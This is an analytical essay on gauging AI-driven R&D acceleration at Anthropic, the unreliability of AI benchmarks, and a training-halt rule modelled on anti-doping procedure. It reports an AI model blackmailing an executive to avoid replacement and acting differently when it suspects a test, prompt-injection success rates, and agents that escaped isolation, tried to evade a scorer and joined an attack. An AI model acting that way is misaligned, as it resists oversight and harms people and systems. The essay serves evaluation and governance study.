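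*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by the time the company released its *Risk Report* (2026) that month. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so Anthropic had to rely more on other indicators. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

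*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's assessment of a different part of the August report. It covers misalignment, the danger that models act on goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

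METR had much better access for its November study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computation and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

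The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, and other reasonable choices gave other figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
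| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The first figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the last two from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

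METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old pace (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). That would easily satisfy the condition that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, but outsiders can't check the 80 per cent. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included METR's reasons for crediting AI, its analysis of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

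Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI development, but the public then has to take METR's word for most of the case. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, apart from a few noted exceptions.

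METR also reviewed the research section of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

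### Met by expectation

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had reached this conclusion from its expectations for future models and how fast it was progressing overall, and not from anything it had observed in current models.

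One day earlier, Anthropic had published a technical description of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

A company has good reason to act on expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it, and a response will be late. But an expectation is much harder to check than a score. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, had concluded from the published figures four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She and the company agreed on the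 threshold but disagreed about whether observed progress met it.

Anthropic did not have to stop training or withdraw a model. It said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its plans for this stage include recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

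Anthropic plans a further policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, seems to accept that voluntary restraint may not be enough. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

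### Where judgement enters an AI test

Someone has to choose the tasks before a test begins. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it may not hold for more complicated work. Models reach top scores on easy tasks, while harder tasks take longer to build and are more difficult to mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published two weeks after the Anthropic study, discusses this problem in METR's own testing of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

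Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. A model working on software needs a program around it, called a scaffold, that lets it open files and run commands. In *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), the research group Epoch AI reported that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's results on a popular coding test by up to 11 per cent, and those of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15 per cent. A weak scaffold can therefore keep a capable model below a threshold without anyone intending it.

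The number of attempts can matter even more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure for a hundred attempts would be:

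1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

The real figure is much lower, presumably because the model resists some kinds of attack almost every time and quickly gives way to others. A tester therefore cannot use a single attempt to work out the risk, and has to decide how persistent a realistic attacker would be. That decision would determine whether this model passes a test with a 10 per cent limit.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not assign the belief at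 random. But such a large gap is a good reason to doubt reassuring results from tests that a model can recognise. Anthropic's August report listed, as a limitation of its risk assessment, the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Scoring looks most objective when a computer does it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests that the model has not seen check whether the fix works. OpenAI introduced the set in August 2024, after 93 software developers helped remove unclear or unfair problems from a larger collection. It became the standard measure of coding ability.

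In February 2026 OpenAI said that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found faulty tests in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests accepted only a fix written in one way, for instance with a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for unrequested features.

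If correct fixes failed all 82, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84 per cent. The best models already scored about 81 per cent. A score above 84 per cent could mean that a model had guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Models could have been remembering answers, because the problems and their solutions were public and had ended up in training data. OpenAI found that leading models, including its competitors', could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problems from memory. The faulty tests lowered scores and the memorised answers raised them, so nobody could correct the total with a fixed adjustment. The developers who screened the set in 2024 had missed many of the faults, which became a serious problem only when models were good enough for the remaining failures to matter.

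### Standards for evaluators

One response is to set rules for the testers. METR helped to launch the AI Evaluator Forum (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), whose first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access, independence and freedom to report. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief review of a company's documents from a deep investigation. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, go further and suggest that governments license private regulators, set the outcomes they must achieve and take away the licences of those that fail.

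Critics doubt that AI tests are ready to have consequences attached. A technical standard normally specifies how to measure an agreed quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical, but AI researchers often disagree about what they are measuring. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) argued that no fixed set of tasks can stand for general ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare results. An accredited evaluator could follow a procedure correctly and still learn little about whether a model is dangerous.

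That objection is much stronger against a common pass mark than against rules on access and reporting. Evaluators don't need to agree on a definition of ability before agreeing to publish how many attempts they allowed, which scaffold they used and which results they left out. They also need some protection from the companies they assess. The reviewers in October expected later work at Anthropic to take place under different terms, which the company itself had announced. In November, Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information.

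## Applying the anti-doping record to an AI halt rule

The recent halts in AI training have been company decisions. Anthropic has delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI's leaders wrote in a 30 November essay that they had paused training and evaluation of their top models in September, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). The essay named no outside verifier, and each company can presumably resume when it likes. A halt rule would instead tie the pause to a test result.

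Nobody seems to have published a comparison between anti-doping and AI testing. *International AI institutions*, a literature review, lists dozens of bodies that could be models for governing AI, including nuclear inspectors, aviation regulators and the commission that sets food standards, but its summary table contains no anti-doping agency. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) uses the word "doping" for a problem with software. The comparison below is therefore new, and nobody has yet had a chance to criticise it.

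### Automatic effect or a deciding body

The best argument for an automatic halt is that people can agree on it before they know whose model will trigger it. Once a model is nearly finished, the people in charge have strong reasons to find the test unconvincing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adding that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a commitment of a kind, but only Anthropic can say when it has come to believe that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises another developer's promise to pause "in the worst case" for giving no explicit threshold and not defining sufficient mitigation.

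People also hesitate to stop things. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI, and they found no stop in about 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents. An automatic rule does not depend on anyone's willingness to act. It also treats rich and poor developers alike, at least in principle, whereas Jannik Sinner could explain his positive test partly because he employed the people who had caused it.

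The first argument for a deciding body is that it can consider facts the rule's drafters did not have. Scientists discovered the inherited EPO variant only after it had produced odd results, and OpenAI found faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified long after developers had screened it. Under a fully automatic rule, a bad test keeps triggering needless halts, or failing to trigger necessary ones, until someone amends the rule.

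Mistaken halts can also be disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company trained a filter that blocked the bypass. Officials ordered the restriction at their own discretion, so the episode is also evidence against letting officials halt models without having to give reasons.

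A rule can combine the two approaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes fixed limits on the computation used in training and a body that may order a pause until it considers continuing safe. Similarly, in sport, a suspension for a serious substance starts at once, and a panel decides later whether it was right. For AI, the most promising version is probably a halt that starts automatically and ends only when someone decides to lift it.

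### Two hundred tasks

Suppose a law requires a developer to halt training if its model passes more than 50 per cent of 200 tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The 200 tasks stand for a much larger number of similar ones, so the score depends partly on which tasks the testers happened to pick. If the model can really do half of all such tasks, the standard error of its score is:

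√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The standard error is about seven tasks. Taken literally, the rule triggers at 101 passes, and a model exactly on the line has almost an even chance of triggering it. WADA allows for this by adding 1.645 standard errors to its thresholds. Here that margin is 11.6 tasks, which raises the trigger to 112 passes and gives a model on the line only about a 5 per cent chance of causing a halt. Someone more worried about missing a dangerous model can subtract the margin instead, which lowers the trigger to 89 and gives a model on the line only about a 5 per cent chance of not causing a halt.

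| Trigger | Chance of a halt if true ability is 45% | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 passes | 58% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 101 passes | 7% | 47% | 91% |
| 112 passes | Under 1% | 5% | 42% |

The margin that protects the developer lets a model at 55 per cent escape more often than not. The margin that protects the public halts most models at 45 per cent. Both margins use the same formula and the same level of confidence, so nobody can choose between them on statistical grounds. The choice depends on which mistake is worse. If *p* is the probability that a model is over the line, a halt is the better bet when:

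*p* × cost of missing a dangerous model > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless halt

If every level of ability seemed equally likely before the test, *p* is about 5 per cent at the lower trigger. Halting there makes sense only if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a needless halt, while waiting for 112 passes makes sense only if a needless halt is 19 times as bad as a miss.

WADA's formula protects the athlete. Drafters who copied it would also copy that choice, perhaps without noticing, so they should write down whom the margin protects and why. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and they faced the same choice. They wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also thought it crucial not to miss dangerous models, and they left the balance open. In a survey they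 cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous" abilities, but much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "sufficiently".

Using 800 tasks would halve the standard error and shrink the margin from about 6 percentage points to about 3, which would make the argument less important. Both sides should welcome that, though good tasks take a long time to write.

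### Whose result counts

Suppose one team of testers gets 48 per cent from the model, or 96 passes, and a second team, with better tools and more patient prompting, gets 60 per cent, or 120 passes. The better elicitation adds 24 passes, twice the margin for sampling error. With the trigger at 112 passes, training would stop only if the second team's result were used.

Gaps this large do occur. Computing's *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests* reported that OpenAI's o1 model scored 30 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in independent testing, against the 50 per cent OpenAI had claimed. Different tools, rather than cheating, might account for some of that gap.

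The 60 per cent should count, because the test is meant to find out what the model can do, and a fair demonstration of an ability outweighs a failed attempt to show it. A result should not count if the model was trained on the test tasks themselves, since that teaches it the answers. The rule should also use the best method, not the luckiest run, because a model whose true score is 48 per cent has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching 112 passes on one fresh set of tasks, but about a 13 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten such sets.

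Developers often test their own models, with good reason. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that a developer's employees are uniquely placed to bring out its models' abilities because they know which techniques work. But a halt rule gives those employees a reason not to try very hard. An anti-doping laboratory should have no comparable stake in finding an athlete clean.

Anti-doping has a version of the elicitation problem. For example, the outcome of the canoeist Adam Seroczynski's case could depend on how small a trace of clenbuterol his laboratory chose to report. A halt rule should therefore set a minimum testing effort, including the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of expert work. It should also require developers to give outside testers their best methods, and state that a higher score from a stronger method counts.

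Outside testers can use those methods only if they have enough access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for evaluators who work in the developer's offices and can see its internal systems and documents. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that evaluation still depends on the companies' goodwill. Even an ordinary customer can lose the right to test. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a law school whose draft contract for an AI product prohibited any "test or review". The vendor removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. A halt law could void such clauses.

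### The developer asks for a retest

Take the 120 passes as the official result. The developer asks for a retest, as an athlete asks for the B sample.

A laboratory has a limited amount of urine, and the drug in it may decay. *Performance Anomaly Detection in Athletics* (2026) reports that a test costs over $800 and that some drugs are detectable for only hours or days after use. AI testers can run the same model again a month later, provided the developer has kept that exact version and its settings. The halt rule should therefore require developers to preserve both.

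An AI test can't be reliably reused once a developer has seen the tasks, because the developer can train the model on them. Tasks also leak into training data by accident. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a format closer to a supervised exam, with questions that testers discard after use. A retest on the old 200 tasks would also repeat any faults in them, just as Diane Modahl's second bottle had probably spoiled along with the first. Testers therefore need a second, unseen set ready before the first test begins.

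The rule also has to specify how to combine the two results. Sport requires both samples to be positive. Under the 112-pass trigger, a model with a true ability of 55 per cent has a 42 per cent chance of triggering a halt on one test, but only a 17 per cent chance of doing so on two independent ones. If the testers instead planned from the start to count all 400 tasks together, the same formula would put the trigger at 217 passes, and the chance would rise to 64 per cent. Requiring two positives protects developers better, cutting the risk for a model exactly on the line from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But it discards information, and a second score just below the trigger would prevent a halt even if the first was very high. Andrus Veerpalu's weakest ratio mattered so much for roughly the same reason.

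### A procedural error

The developer then discovers that the testers left an internet connection open during 30 of the original 200 tasks, so the model could have looked up answers. Under Article 3.2 of the World Anti-Doping Code, a panel would consider whether the error could have caused the result.

In this case the panel could calculate whether the halt stands. Suppose the model passed 20 of the 30 affected tasks. If the testers discard all 30, it has 100 passes out of 170. The developer-protecting trigger for 170 tasks is 96 passes, so the halt stands. If the model had passed 26 of the 30, it would have 94 passes left, which is below the trigger, and the halt would not stand. The parties need a record of every task to settle this, much as the arbitrators in Floyd Landis's case needed the laboratory's raw files.

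The rule should therefore place the burden of proof on whoever holds the records, who in an outside test will often be the tester. Better still, the testers could run 30 new tasks within a week, with the connection closed, while the halt remains in force. AI testers can usually repeat the original conditions, while athletes and laboratories often cannot and so argue about what an error might have caused.

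Errors can also lower a score. A broken tool might make the model fail tasks it could otherwise do, and the developer would have no reason to complain. A halt rule should give a regulator, or an employee who reports the fault, the right to demand a rerun after a low score.

Testers may also run late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the US government's testing centre evaluates models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline. If the centre were understaffed, developers could release models before it had finished evaluating them. By contrast, one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, promises to halt development if the company's models exceed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous abilities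 are ready. Halting is the safer default, but it would let a regulator stop a company merely by being slow, so the rule also needs a deadline for the testers and enough money for them to meet it.

### A disputed limit

Next the developer attacks the limit itself, asking why it is 50 per cent and why the test uses these tasks. Veerpalu won because nobody could show his arbitrators that WADA had set its limit in the right place. The US government risks the same problem, because the White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, according to the Axios report quoted in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026). Although the tasks have to stay secret, drafters should publish the reasons for the limit, with the supporting data, before the first case.

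A current proposal shows how hard it is to find a suitable number. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and people usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models.

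But companies divide text into pieces differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per piece. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the document into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,600, they report losses per piece of 0.77 and 0.63, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7.

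Dividing by characters instead of pieces would fix that, but each company also measures on its own private code. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made this objection on 4 December and added that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful outputs. In his figures, as reported in The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of ability.

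In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared text. They worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They still support the proposal, ideally with a limit on new training methods too, but note that it doesn't specify who would adjudicate.

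A doping laboratory can check its instruments against a purified sample of the drug, but AI developers have no equivalent reference standard for hacking ability. Testing models on the same text would let developers compare how well they predict it, though someone would still have to judge which scores indicate danger.

The halt rule must also cover changes to the limit while a case is open. When WADA raises a limit, athletes with pending samples benefit immediately. Under the same policy, a halted developer would have a strong incentive to lobby for a higher limit. A halt rule could instead apply a new limit only to new tests, with a separate procedure for correcting a proven mistake.

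### A compromised tester

Someone inside the testing body could pass test tasks to a rival developer. The Moscow laboratory is the obvious warning, since its chemists were competent but still hid what they found. An AI testing body could be an even more attractive target than an anti-doping laboratory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

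Suspicion can do damage even when a tester is honest. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the effective altruism movement. Testers who depend on developers raise a different worry. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies describe their own evaluations in the language of technical standards, and so borrow an authority that real standards get from expert consensus. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a joint organisation of developers and evaluators in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Such an organisation might improve evaluators' access, but it would do less for their independence.

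An AI model, unlike a urine sample, can also tamper with the test. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another managed to communicate. They reached the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer, and 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Perez cites outside investigators who thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

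Spot checks on negative results would probably have exposed the Moscow laboratory, and AI regulators could go further. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a second team could repeat every test that found a model below the limit. The rule should require this, keep the scoring system out of the model's reach, and void every result from a compromised tester, including results below the limit. Different bodies should set the limit, run the test and lift the halt. Sport largely separates these jobs, although WADA sets the limits, accredits the laboratories that apply them, and can appeal against the outcome. Advisers on a proposed new body for integrity in sport want it to be more independent than WADA, according to Play the Game's *ClearingSport advisors call on sports to engage in debate* (2025).

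### A request to close the case

Finally, the developer accepts the score but asks the regulator to drop the matter. It might say that it has added safeguards, that a foreign rival is about to overtake it, or that the armed forces need the model. Only the first reason concerns whether the model is dangerous. The regulator may well want to hear the others, but it should not record them as doubts about the test.

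A halt rule could usefully copy the outside expert and written decision in Article 7.8 of the 2027 Code, and add guaranteed publication. Someone with an interest in a strict outcome also needs the right to appeal, because the developer and a sympathetic regulator will not appeal against their own agreement. The same requirements should apply to settlements, because the next athlete could learn little from Jannik Sinner's.

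The pressure to close a case will be strongest if only one company has to stop. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, other developers working on similar models pause too, and everyone resumes only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Among the companies taking part, that would remove much of the argument that stopping means falling behind rivals. Competition law may forbid companies to agree on such a pause among themselves.

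Unlike a doping ban, a halt may have no end date. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained when operation could resume. Drafters should settle in advance who may end a halt and on what evidence. They could also allow training to restart in stages, as access to Anthropic's models resumed in June.

### Few cases and unequal costs

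Anti-doping authorities sanction well over a thousand athletes in a normal year, so they can notice patterns and correct bad rules. AI halts would be rare. If the first ten were all justified, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of such halts are mistakes. It may also never become clear whether a halted model would have done harm.

Regulators could practise by applying the rule to older models, without consequences, to see which ones it would have stopped. They could also copy WADA's use of double-blind samples by giving testers a model whose makers have secretly trained it to hide a known ability. This would show whether the testers can find hidden abilities, but only ones that somebody has thought to hide.

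Errors also have different consequences in the two fields. A missed doper takes a medal from someone else, but a laboratory may still catch the doper by retesting a stored sample years later, as happened to Ivan Tsikhan. If a developer releases a model that helps someone cause a mass-casualty attack, a later retest will not undo the harm. A wrongly banned runner may lose the best years of a short career, whereas a wrongly halted developer can save the model and resume training from the same point. The developer will still have lost time, money and perhaps its lead, and its customers will have waited for something useful.

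Counting a miss as 19 times worse than a needless halt does not seem excessive for abilities that could contribute to many deaths, and the 89-pass trigger is defensible for them. The same trigger would be hard to justify for an ability that mostly makes programmers faster.
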